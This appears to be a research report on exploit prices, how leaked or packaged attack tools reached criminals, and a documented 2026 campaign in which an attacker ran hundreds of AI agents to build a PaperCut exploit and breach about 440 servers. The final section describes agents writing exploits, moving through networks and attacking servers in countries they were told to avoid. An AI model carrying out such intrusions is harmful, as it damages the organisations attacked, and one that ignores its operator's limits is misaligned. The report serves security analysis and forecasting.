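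### Offers, listings and sales

The price of an exploit is harder to look up than a skilled employee's salary. Brokers, who buy exploits and resell them mainly to governments, advertise what they would pay for one that meets their conditions. Sellers on criminal forums post what they hope to get. Neither figure shows that a sale took place. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, treats mixing up these kinds of price as the most common mistake in the field.

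In November 2015, Zerodium became the first broker to publish a full price list. Crowdfense, a rival, expanded its programme in 2024, and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists Crowdfense's offers for the main targets. The table compares them with Zerodium's, as recorded in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*.

| Target | Zerodium's offer, 2015 | Crowdfense's offer, 2024 |
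|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $500,000 | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone | $100,000 | Up to $5 million |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | None listed | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari | $80,000 | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | $80,000 | Up to $3 million |
| Full control of a computer from a limited account | $50,000 | None listed |

Most of these offers are for complete exploit chains. Crowdfense considers only fully working, top-quality exploits, according to SecurityWeek, and it pays $10,000 to $9 million for complete chains and other exclusive capabilities. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for a chain that compromises an iPhone or Android phone.

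Exploits for network edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company and the internet, seem to be far cheaper. One forum seller asked $30,000 for an exploit for FortiOS, the software that runs Fortinet's firewalls, which is about 1/200 of Crowdfense's offer for an iPhone exploit. An asking price and a broker's offer aren't strictly comparable, but that alone can't explain a factor of 200. The low price matters because a firewall exploit can let an attacker into a company, which is worth more to most criminals than access to one person's phone.

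Good evidence exists for only a few sales. It comes from a court case, press investigations, and emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company.

| Year | Exploit | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Linux | A US government agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone | A US government contractor | $250,000 |
| 2013 to 2015 | Flash, three exploits, not exclusive | Hacking Team | $39,000 to $45,000 each |
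| 2014 | Windows, full control from a limited account, exclusive | Hacking Team | $95,000 |
| 2014 to 2015 | Adobe Reader, exclusive | Hacking Team | $80,500 |
| 2016 | Unlocking an iPhone 5C | FBI | $900,000 |
| 2020 to 2025 | Eight exploits stolen from a US defence contractor | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

None of these prices is within an ordinary attacker's $10,000, but they are also far below the prices that make headlines. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* suggests that brokers have usually paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, but its example, Operation Zero, doesn't fit that range. The eight stolen exploits brought in an average of $162,500 each, less than 1% of the advertised $20 million. The comparison is also between different goods, since the $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone and there is no sign that the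 stolen exploits were that valuable. The thief, a manager at the contractor, was not in a strong position to bargain either.

Hacking Team's emails give a better idea of how far negotiation moves a price. The seller of the Windows exploit asked for $150,000 and accepted 63% of that. The seller of the Adobe Reader exploit listed it at $100,000 and got 81% of the asking price.

Forum listings are the weakest evidence. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of listings for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the listings, WordPress for 15% (nearly all of them for third-party add-ons), and Fortinet for 7%. Some deals closed in under six hours. Sellers said in only a quarter of the listings that the exploit worked on the current version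 of the software, and BI.ZONE offers no independent confirmation that any of the exploits worked.

According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the flaws BI.ZONE saw for sale have never been publicly described. This could be because buyers kept real exploits secret or because many of the flaws never existed. A fraudster can ask $17,000 for an iPhone exploit chain as easily as $7 million, so a low asking price does not show that such chains have become cheap.

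### Why exploits sell for more than the labour in them

Developers and brokers told Ablon and Bogart that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000 in the mid-2010s, and some for as much as $300,000. Subscriptions cost about the same per exploit. In 2011, the security company Endgame advertised 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. Typical prices were roughly two to three times RAND's estimate of $29,900 for labour.

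Part of the difference pays for work on failed projects, which the estimate leaves out. If only one project in three ended in a sale, each sale would have to cover about $90,000 of work, and most of the apparent profit would disappear. The success rate isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how profitable the business is. Developers also pay for test equipment, and middlemen take a 15% to 17% commission, according to *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026).

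Sellers of exploits bear much of the risk. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) compares the trade to a customer saying "bring me a rock", because buyers usually don't specify which exploit they want and can't inspect it before paying. The longer an exploit stays on the market, the more likely it is to lose its value. d'Antoine runs Margin Research, an offensive security company, so this description comes from an insider with a commercial interest in the trade.

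Buyers pay for things that take no extra programming, such as exclusivity. If several customers use the same exploit, any of them might get caught and lead the software's maker to fix the flaw, which would ruin the exploit for the others. Hacking Team paid about twice as much for its exclusive exploits as for its non-exclusive ones, but the exploits targeted different programs, so exclusivity may explain only part of the gap. Secrecy also matters, even after the buyer has finished with the exploit. Ellis points out that an exploit discovered by a victim can be worse than worthless, because it may show who was behind the attack and how they work.

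Buyers also pay more for reliability. Earlier RAND work estimated that governments and criminals paid about ten times what software makers paid for reports of flaws, largely because a software maker often needs only a description, while a government wants an exploit that works every time. Reliability problems caused the longest delays in BUSBY's records, and one exploit worked well in the laboratory but not in real use. An AI-built exploit that succeeds once in a test may still need much more work before a government would buy it. Criminals can often accept less reliable exploits because they can move on to another victim when one fails.

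An exploit also needs upkeep, since each software update may break it. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million chain that costs $200,000 a month to maintain. Thirty-five months of maintenance would cost as much as the chain. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a government might pay more for a supplier who promises to keep an exploit working.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that BUSBY's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before outsiders disclosed the flaw, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They found no type of flaw or software that reliably predicted a long life. In more recent RAND work, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues also stress how uncertain these lifespans are.

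Buyers protect themselves by paying in instalments. Hacking Team paid half the price of one Flash exploit immediately and the rest over the following two months. Ellis describes a broker who paid nothing until the exploit had passed a two-week check, then paid a first share, and paid the rest over three to six months. If payments stop when somebody fixes the flaw, the seller may never receive the full price.

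There are few buyers, and some have large budgets. In 2013 the US National Security Agency set aside $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities, enough for about 250 at $100,000 each. With so few buyers, there is no standard price. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit. One agency offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency offered $10,000 for the same exploit.

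### What a price reveals about difficulty

Developers don't usually keep selling at a loss, so if they repeatedly sell a certain kind of exploit for $40,000, it must cost them less than that on average, including failed attempts. A low price that buyers actually pay is therefore good evidence that the work is cheap for experts. Stolen exploits are an exception, because the thief didn't pay to develop them.

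A high price is much harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how much is due to the difficulty of the work and how much to demand. The FBI paid $900,000 to get into one iPhone during a terrorism investigation that had attracted worldwide attention, and Ablon and Bogart think the high demand probably drove up the price. The work may have cost the seller a small fraction of that. Buyers offer more for phone exploits than for almost anything else, partly because phones are hard to attack and partly because intelligence agencies badly want what is on them.

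Price differences between similar targets are not much more reliable as a guide to which ones an AI can attack cheaply. In 2012, *Forbes* estimated that an exploit for Firefox or Safari sold for $60,000 to $150,000, and one for Chrome or Internet Explorer for $80,000 to $200,000, about a third more. The gap was far wider for GLM-5.3, which could break into Firefox but not Chrome. Both browsers have changed enormously since 2012, but a more recent price list, published by Crowdfense in 2024, puts Chrome slightly below Safari.

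Most AI-built exploits in published tests aren't the kind brokers buy, because brokers want flaws that nobody else knows about. An n-day exploit uses a flaw that is already public, so its market value can be close to zero, however hard it was to build and even while it still works on many computers. A $3 million offer for a Chrome exploit therefore isn't directly comparable to a $1,000 attack on Firefox built from public fixes. In the latest Firefox attacks, only the second flaw, which was unpublished, might have been worth something to a broker.

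A researcher can also sell to the software's own maker, whose prices are public. Apple has offered up to $300,000 for breaking out of its browser's main layer of isolation and $1 million for going on to take much deeper control of the device. Brokers offer more for similar work, but the seller faces no legal risk with Apple, and Apple doesn't need the flaw to stay secret.

Ordinary attackers were never likely to buy in this market, and many don't need to, because other people sell access to companies they have already broken into. The Russian security company Positive Technologies found that such access usually costs between $100 and $10,000, according to CNews' *Доступ к инфраструктуре компаний на теневом рынке можно купить за 100$* (2026). An attacker who doesn't care which small company they get into can buy access for less than the model fees for one Firefox attack. Cheap exploits matter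 most to attackers who want a particular victim that nobody is selling access to, or who want to break into thousands of systems at once.

### Have prices moved since early 2026?

If AI had made exploits much easier to produce, we might expect their prices to have fallen. Nobody seems to have published comparable prices from before and after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so we don't yet know whether they have.

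The available prices are too old to show whether AI has made exploits cheaper. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that finding flaws has not become a commodity, because new supply would have lowered prices, but top offers rose from tens of thousands of dollars to millions over about a decade. That is a reasonable argument about earlier tools, but nearly all of the rise came before AI could build difficult exploits. Crowdfense's highest offer, for instance, rose from $3 million in 2019, as reported by Cyber Defense Magazine, to $9 million in 2024. Its lowest offer fell from $100,000 to $10,000 over the same period. This could mean that simple exploits were already getting cheaper, but Crowdfense had also added new kinds of target.

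People in the business report that the market is changing. In an August 2026 essay, d'Antoine proposed the term "half-day" for an exploit that is still technically a zero-day but attacks software that AI models search so intensively that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. A half-day is as useful as any other zero-day, but only for a short time, so d'Antoine expects buyers and sellers to work much faster and thinks that lone hackers can probably no longer make a living from one perfect exploit. The essay gives no prices, but it mentions that Apple has paused its reward programme, which d'Antoine links to the difficulty of fixing flaws as fast as AI can find them. If that is the reason, the pause would reflect Apple's workload more than the value of an exploit.

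Prices might fall because AI makes exploits so easy to build that sellers undercut one another, which would be good for attackers. They might also fall because defenders find and fix flaws so quickly that an exploit soon stops working, which would be bad for attackers. The size of the fall would help to distinguish these causes from a simple saving on wages. If labour makes up $30,000 of a $75,000 price and sellers pass on the whole saving, free labour would lower the price by 40%. A larger fall would suggest that exploits had also become less scarce or shorter-lived.

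Comparing buyers would also help. Suppose, as Ablon and Bogart did, that an exploit has the same chance of failing on any given day. If its average life is L and the buyer needs it for a period T, it will work for an average of L(1 − e^(−T/L)) of that time. The table shows what happens if AI shortens the average life from 6.9 years to one year.

| Buyer needs the exploit for | Working time if average life is 6.9 years | Working time if average life is one year | Loss |
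|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.2 months | 7.6 months | 32% |
| Five years | 42.7 months | 11.9 months | 72% |

Shorter exploit lifetimes would therefore lower the price of long-term access most. An intelligence agency that wants to watch someone for years would lose most of what it paid for, while a criminal who plans to attack thousands of servers over a weekend would lose almost nothing. If the price of exploits for quick use fell just as sharply, easier production would be the more likely cause. A rise in the number of sales would also suggest that exploits had become cheaper to produce.

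A rise in prices would be just as ambiguous. Defenders might have used AI to clear out the flaws that are easy to find. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the extreme case, in which defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left. But prices could also rise without exploits becoming harder to build, because buyers whose exploits keep failing might need to replace them more often, which would increase demand. Ordinary attackers would not necessarily be worse off in either case, because every fix gives them another n-day to exploit.

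If prices stayed the same, AI might have had no effect on the hardest targets, or the effects of cheaper production and shorter exploit lives might have cancelled out. Governments might also have used AI to build more of their own exploits, so that fewer sales took place at the old price. Or the published figures might be out of date, since brokers can leave an offer on a website for years. Ablon and Bogart also heard that exploit developers and brokers often give journalists exaggerated prices to influence the market.

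Prices at the top of the market probably won't show the first signs of change. Ellis expects AI to make flaws in less carefully built software cheap to find, while experts who use AI keep their lead in finding flaws in phones and leading browsers. If that is right, an iPhone chain could still cost millions long after exploits for WordPress add-ons and office firewalls become almost free. Confirmed sales of those cheaper exploits would be much more informative about ordinary attackers than another record offer for a phone exploit, but buyers and sellers have the least reason to make those sales public.

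## How did earlier attack tools spread to ordinary criminals?

Most criminals used attack tools that somebody had published, rented out, cracked or leaked, rather than paying broker prices. Tools took anywhere from days to years to reach criminals, depending largely on whether people could use them without understanding how they worked.

### Why Metasploit didn't arm every amateur

In 2003, the American security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits with a common set of controls. Before then, someone who found an exploit online often had to repair it and rewrite the payload, the part that runs once the attacker is in. Metasploit kept exploits and payloads separate so that users could mix them. Twenty exploits and twenty payloads give up to 400 combinations. Skilled people still had to write each exploit, but others could then use it with little effort.

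Many people in the industry overestimated the damage that amateurs would do with Metasploit, expecting it to turn every one of them into a serious threat. In 2011, the security strategist Joshua Corman coined "HD Moore's Law" for the idea that a casual attacker's power grows as fast as Metasploit does. The law fairly describes what an amateur could try, but it was too strong as a forecast of damage, partly because amateurs could already attack without Metasploit. For example, the German teenager who wrote the Sasser worm of 2004 relied on exploit code that somebody else had put online, and the worm began spreading 17 days after Microsoft published the fix.

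Microsoft also made Windows harder to attack. In August 2004, an update to Windows XP turned on the firewall by default, which shielded most home computers from uninvited connections. It could also stop the computer from running code in areas of memory meant only for data. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007, began loading programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit that relied on a fixed address would usually crash. Experts could often get round these defences, but an amateur with a broken exploit had to wait for somebody to publish a better one.

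Defenders used Metasploit too. A security team could break into its own company's server and show the result to a manager who had ignored a written warning. Because the exploits were public, makers of antivirus and intrusion-detection products could study the same attacks amateurs would use. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and has sold a commercial version to professional testers ever since.

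Criminals weren't especially eager for new exploits, either. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2022), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, examined records of about two million attacks and found that attackers tend to keep using an old exploit as long as it works. Someone still making money from last year's flaw gains little from a free exploit for a new one. Nobody has measured how much crime there would have been without Metasploit, so it is hard to say which of these explanations matters most.

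### Exploits for rent

Exploit kits automated more of the attack. A kit runs on a web server, checks each visitor's browser and add-ons, picks an exploit that fits, and installs whatever malware the customer has supplied. Criminal developers built the kits to rent out, so ordinary criminals could use them from the start. Blackhole, which appeared in 2010, cost about $500 a month or $1,500 a year. A year's licence cost about a twentieth of RAND's estimate for the labour in one zero-day exploit, although Blackhole mostly used flaws that software makers had already fixed.

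Customers still had to attract visitors and make money from infected computers, but other criminals sold help with both. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier et al., 2012) studied 77,000 malicious web addresses and found that Blackhole accounted for 29% of them. The sites installed 32 well-known families of malware. In 2015 the networking company Cisco estimated that ransomware delivered by a later kit, Angler, earned about $60 million a year. That estimate is rough because Cisco had good data on only about half of Angler's activity and doubled the result.

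Kit developers could also add a new exploit quickly once it became public. In July 2015, a hacker published the internal files of the surveillance company Hacking Team, which included a Flash exploit. Several kits were using it within three days, before Adobe had released a fix, so anyone renting those kits got a zero-day at no extra charge.

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in 2013, but customers moved to rival kits. The exploit kit business shrank permanently only later, as browsers stopped running Flash and Java, the add-ons that kits had mostly attacked.

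### Cobalt Strike and the work inside a network

The American developer Raphael Mudge released Cobalt Strike in 2012. Security testers use it to imitate a skilled intruder who is already inside a network, and who controls captured machines and moves on to others. A licence cost about $3,500 a year and the seller vetted its customers, so criminals used cracked copies.

By 2016, a gang that robbed banks was basing its malware on Cobalt Strike. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said in 2018 that the gang had cost banks more than €1 billion. The gang had been active since 2013, however, and did part of that damage with earlier tools. Many ransomware gangs later adopted Cobalt Strike. In 2023, Microsoft linked cracked copies of it to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

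Cobalt Strike took about four years to become the basis of a major gang's attacks, and longer to become commonplace, even though cracking a licence is not difficult. The tool saves time for someone who already knows what to do in a stranger's network, but everyone else has to be taught. In 2021 an unhappy associate of the ransomware group Conti published the group's manuals for recruits, which included instructions for Cobalt Strike.

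Cobalt Strike reduced the work attackers had to do on each target, whereas Metasploit and the exploit kits mainly made exploits easier to obtain. That may be why Cobalt Strike became so important to ransomware even though it contains few exploits.

### EternalBlue: from spies to a worm

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, an exploit for the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft published a fix on March 14, 2017. On April 14, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other NSA tools.

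The first criminals known to profit from the leak attracted little attention. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes a campaign that took over computers and used them to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. It had begun by May 2, 18 days after the leak, and possibly by April 24. When Proofpoint put a vulnerable computer on the open internet, the malware infected it within 20 minutes.

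Three of the campaign's payment addresses had received a total of more than $43,000, and Proofpoint expected to find many more addresses. The attackers paid nothing for the exploit, and their servers found and infected victims automatically, so they could profit even if each computer earned them very little. They also closed the flaw on each computer they infected to keep rivals out, which may have limited the later damage from WannaCry.

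WannaCry began spreading on May 12, 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the leak. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom, and copied itself from one computer to the next without anyone directing it. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, says that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,494 cancelled appointments. The government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The cost would have been higher if a researcher had not found a way to switch WannaCry off on the first evening.

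Every health organisation that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most were on Windows 7, for which a patch was available. The health service's technology body had sent urgent alerts in March and April but had no power to make hospitals act. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

NotPetya followed on June 27, 74 days after the leak. It spread through EternalBlue and stolen passwords, and destroyed data on the computers it reached. The US Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses from the defendants' malware at nearly $1 billion for three victims. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives worldwide estimates of up to $10 billion.

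The Irregular Warfare Initiative, which studies conflict short of conventional war, added up companies' publicly reported losses and got $4.9 billion. The other half of the $10 billion is therefore much less certain. But public figures leave out harm to firms that were never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that disruption spread from the companies hit directly to their customers, amplifying the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few other suppliers lost the most.

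Neither WannaCry nor NotPetya, the usual examples of what happens when a powerful tool leaks, was the work of ordinary criminals. US prosecutors blamed WannaCry on a programmer working for North Korea and NotPetya on Russian military intelligence. Both are good evidence of how much damage a leaked exploit can do in a self-spreading attack, but the coin miners' 18 days is a better measure of how quickly ordinary criminals start using one.

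### Coruna and DarkSword

Two iPhone exploit kits have recently spread in the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits forming five complete chains, which attack an iPhone when its owner visits a web page. Google first saw parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected targets. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the kit on Ukrainian websites by July, and by December it was on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites.

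The last of these users was a criminal group operating from China, which wanted money and attacked anyone who visited its websites with a vulnerable iPhone. Its malware searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details. The CyberWire cites at least 42,000 compromised devices.

The Coruna exploit kit probably began as a government tool. *Coruna* (2026) found that one of the kit's exploits was an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, an espionage campaign that the paper's publisher, the Russian security company Kaspersky, had discovered on its own employees' phones. iVerify (2026), which sells iPhone security, says it has "some evidence" that the kit is a leaked US government framework.

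Google doesn't know how Coruna changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Insiders are one possible source for such a market. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that the defence contractor's manager who sold eight exploits to a Russian broker had contracts that included further payments for continuing support. The Justice Department doesn't connect that case to Coruna.

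DarkSword spread faster because somebody put it online. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) identifies the first known user as a group that attacked people in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, also used it, as did the Russian group that had used Coruna. Some of them handled it badly. At one point, the Saudi campaign's software chose the same exploit regardless of the phone's iOS version, so a group can evidently run an advanced exploit chain without the skill to maintain it.

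Google published its findings on March 18, 2026, and a version of the DarkSword kit was on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 23. Three days later, a Russian state group sent a wave of emails with links to DarkSword, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that Proofpoint, which spotted the emails, did not see the kit reach a victim.

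Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* (2026) reports, based on internet scans, that at least seven unrelated operators had DarkSword by July 30. The company counted 180 websites linked to DarkSword, but this overstates the number of attackers because one operator can run dozens of sites. It may also overstate the number of working attacks, since 49 of the 100 such sites Censys checked in April contained none of the known exploit files.

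The leaked kit was in use on dozens of websites within 38 days of appearing on GitHub. The operators had left the parts that steal data unchanged and mostly altered the parts that depend on the phone's version of iOS. Their motives are uncertain, but the kit steals passwords and cryptocurrency, and some sites also imitated Apple's or Amazon's login pages.

Experts disagree about how alarming this is. In CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*, Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future worries that the leak could "democratize" iPhone exploits, which had largely been limited to governments. Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, says Apple's defences worked because phones with the latest updates were safe.

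Both are partly right. Up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18, the version that DarkSword attacks, so criminals had plenty of potential victims. But Apple had fixed the flaws by the time criminals got either kit, and Coruna worked only on phones that had missed almost two years of updates. Both kits also need the victim to open a web page. Neither let ordinary criminals silently compromise an up-to-date phone, which is the hardest of the five targets.

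### Weeks for a leak, years for a skill

The table measures each lag from the event that made wider use possible or, if that event is unknown, from the first known use.

| Tool | Who had it first | How criminals got it | Period measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Its author | Free download | From release in 2003 | None to obtain it, years to use it well |
| Blackhole | Criminal developers | Rental | From launch in 2010 | None |
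| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | A surveillance company | Leak, then rented kits | Leak to use, July 2015 | Under 3 days |
| Cobalt Strike | Professional testers | Cracked copies | Release in 2012 to bank robberies in 2016 | About 4 years |
| EternalBlue | The NSA | Leak | Leak to coin mining, April to May 2017 | 18 days, possibly 10 |
| Coruna | A surveillance vendor's customer | Unknown, perhaps resale | First sighting to criminal use, 2025 | About 10 months |
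| DarkSword | Surveillance vendors and other groups | Leak | Leak to dozens of websites, March to April 2026 | At most 38 days |

Once a finished exploit is public, criminals start using it within a few weeks at most. They don't need to know why it works, and they have reason to hurry because each update leaves fewer potential victims. Tools that need a skilled operator take years to spread, even when they are free.

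The short lags are a biased sample, because leaks that nobody exploited rarely make the news. The Shadow Brokers published many tools, most of them far less famous than EternalBlue. The table also leaves out how long each tool stayed secret before it leaked, which was years for EternalBlue.

The skill needed to exploit iPhones can spread slowly. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki (2026), in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, point out that many of the flaws in Coruna and DarkSword had no public exploit for years after Apple fixed them. Anyone could study the fixes, but only a small number of companies and government contractors had the techniques for turning such flaws into a working chain. The leaks released those techniques along with the exploits.

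### A leaked tool, a packaged tool or more skilled workers?

The best guide among these histories depends on what an AI model does for an attacker. An open-weight model is much like a leaked tool. Its developer can't recall it, and anyone with the money to run it has its full ability on the first day. If criminals adopt it as quickly as they adopted EternalBlue, defenders should expect weeks between a capable model's release and its first serious misuse. The open-weight lag, now several months, would correspond to the years the NSA held EternalBlue.

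EternalBlue did not work on computers with Microsoft's fix, so it became less valuable as more of them were updated, whereas a model can use the next fix to build another exploit. But EternalBlue worked for anyone at almost no cost, while attackers using a model pay for each attempt, which may fail. They also need a harness, so an estimate of weeks is reasonable only if somebody publishes one or the model works well without a special one.

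People who think the alarm about AI is overdone can point out that Metasploit also put expert work within reach of amateurs, and that defenders adapted. Software makers are again making their products harder to attack, and they can search for flaws with the same models attackers use. Safeguards on commercial models may turn out much like the licence checks on Cobalt Strike, which hindered casual users but not determined ones.

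Metasploit contained only the exploits that people had written for it. When Microsoft changed Windows and an exploit stopped working, amateurs couldn't fix it, which is much of the reason Metasploit fell short of predictions. A capable AI agent can work out what went wrong and try something else. Metasploit's history is still reassuring in cases where agents get stuck too, as GLM-5.3 did on Chrome.

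A model may therefore be more like a new supply of skilled workers. It can attack a program that nobody has written an exploit for, and its user pays roughly by the amount of work done. It may also be able to do some of the work inside a network that once required a trained person with Cobalt Strike. The main objection is that skilled criminals, besides having technical ability, know which companies can pay, whom to trust with the money, and when a plan is about to get them caught. Models' abilities are also more uneven than people's usually are. A model can solve a 12-hour puzzle in minutes and then lose track of a long attack.

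The supply of human experts grows slowly because each one takes years to train. Releasing a model's weights makes the same ability available to everyone at once, and only the cost of chips limits how many copies can work. Such a model is probably best described as skilled labour that can spread as quickly as a leaked tool. That combination has no close precedent, so earlier cases are more useful for setting limits on the timing than for predicting a date. EternalBlue suggests how quickly criminals could start using these models, and Cobalt Strike suggests how long many of them could take to use them well.

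Leaked tools and AI models may also make each other more useful to attackers. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that models can now learn the once-secret techniques in Coruna and DarkSword and apply them to new flaws. They don't show that any model has learned them, and they work for iVerify, which benefits if companies worry about iPhone attacks. But attackers wouldn't have to wait for a model to be trained on a leaked kit, because an agent can read the kit as it works.

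The kinds of software criminals attack should eventually show which comparison is right. Metasploit and the exploit kits gave their users the same exploits, so attacks concentrated on the same popular programs. If AI mostly works like another packaged tool, that will continue, and defenders can concentrate on a short list of flaws. If it works like skilled labour, amateurs will start exploiting obscure products with no published exploits.

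## Have ordinary attackers begun using autonomous exploitation?

Criminals now use AI agents to build exploits and break into real organisations, and the best-documented of these criminals used a model anyone can download. Nobody has yet caught a complete beginner doing the same. Most of the evidence comes from security companies that saw part of an attack. They can often show that an attacker used AI, but they have more trouble telling how much the AI did alone or how skilled the attacker was.

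### Two days of attacks on PaperCut

PaperCut is a program that organisations use to track and charge for printing. On August 27, 2026, its maker published emergency fixes for two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to study attackers, reports that someone who probably speaks Russian began using AI to build an exploit for the flaws four days later. By September 2, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations running them, and 204 of the servers were in education.

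The attacker used hundreds of agents running on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, with OpenAI's programming tool Codex as the harness. The attacker started at 14:44 UTC on August 31 with an empty workspace. The agents downloaded PaperCut's announcement and the program's old and new versions, searched for published exploits, compared the versions and wrote exploits. They also built a small test network. At 18:39, less than four hours after the start, they broke into a real organisation's server in Australia, and by 21:00 they controlled the organisation's whole network.

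The main campaign began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in an hour. In two-thirds of cases, though, the agents got no further than the PaperCut server, perhaps obtaining some passwords.

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 100% |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Collected deeper secrets of the system or network | 147 | 33% |
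| Took full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

When the agents took full control, they needed between 5 and 144 minutes. The total of 12 may understate what they could do, because the attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in. But difficulty must also have kept the total down. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files that the attacker accidentally exposed online. On September 3, those files listed 398 targets still in progress, 367 of them as failed or incomplete.

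Some of the 12 networks were also easy for the agents to take over, because PaperCut was running on the machine that controlled the network or already had administrator rights over it. Elsewhere, an ordinary defence, a filter from the internet company Cloudflare, stopped the attack on at least one server.

### How much of the work did the AI do?

The exposed files include notes that an AI assistant seems to have kept for its own later sessions, listing finished tasks, obstacles and next steps. One entry records that the user had interrupted a long scan and lists changes that would make the next one faster. Another sorts 291 failed attacks by cause. In 60 of them, the exploit had worked but a later step had failed, so the attacker could fix that step without starting again. The notes also describe correcting a check that had counted some break-ins as successful before they happened.

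Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". A person interrupted scans and decided which countries to exclude, and the software once paused for permission to continue. When the campaign's own exploit proved unreliable, the attacker added a ready-made one from Metasploit. The campaign was therefore not strictly autonomous, but none of these interventions required skill at writing exploits.

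Much of the campaign's speed came from ordinary software. Its main program, which AI helped to write, could attack 200 servers at once and retry incomplete attacks for up to 100 rounds, without needing a model for each attempt. The AI was useful for irregular work, such as finding out why an attack had failed and changing the code. It lowered the cost of the exploit, and once the program worked, each extra victim probably cost very little in model fees.

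The attacker also lacked full control of the agents. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. A later note repeats the instruction to leave out four of the countries, so the attacker seems to have noticed. A criminal in Russia who attacks Russian organisations by mistake runs a much higher risk of arrest, so some criminals have good reason not to let agents act unsupervised.

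### Was the attacker ordinary?

An ordinary attacker could have afforded the AI. AISI's price for a long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro was $1.19 per 100 million tokens. If the attacker used that model, $10,000 would have paid for about 19 runs of 100 million tokens for each of the 440 servers. The attacker also needed servers to work from and a service that finds exposed systems, but neither is likely to have cost thousands of dollars for such a short campaign.

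It is less clear how skilled the attacker was. GreyNoise had been watching the same internet address since early July, when someone was using it to attack products from five other companies, including the firewall makers Palo Alto and SonicWall. The list of countries to avoid also came from earlier campaigns. Several criminals can use one rented address, so the same person may not have made all the July attacks, but the reused list suggests that this was not a first attempt.

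Someone can be experienced in running attacks without being skilled at writing exploits, and leaving the files of a live campaign open to the public is a beginner's mistake. The attacker was most likely an experienced criminal, or a small group, who used AI for exploit work they couldn't or didn't want to do themselves. Such an attacker is close to RAND's second tier, which the experts had already scored at 4 out of 5 for attacks on flaws with a fix available. They could probably have attacked some PaperCut servers without AI, but not hundreds within two days of starting work on the exploit.

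GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker planned to sell the access or use it. Even at $100 per organisation, the bottom of the usual price range, access to all 395 would have sold for $39,500. But the attacker would have had to find buyers for all 395 before the victims repaired their servers, which could have been difficult.

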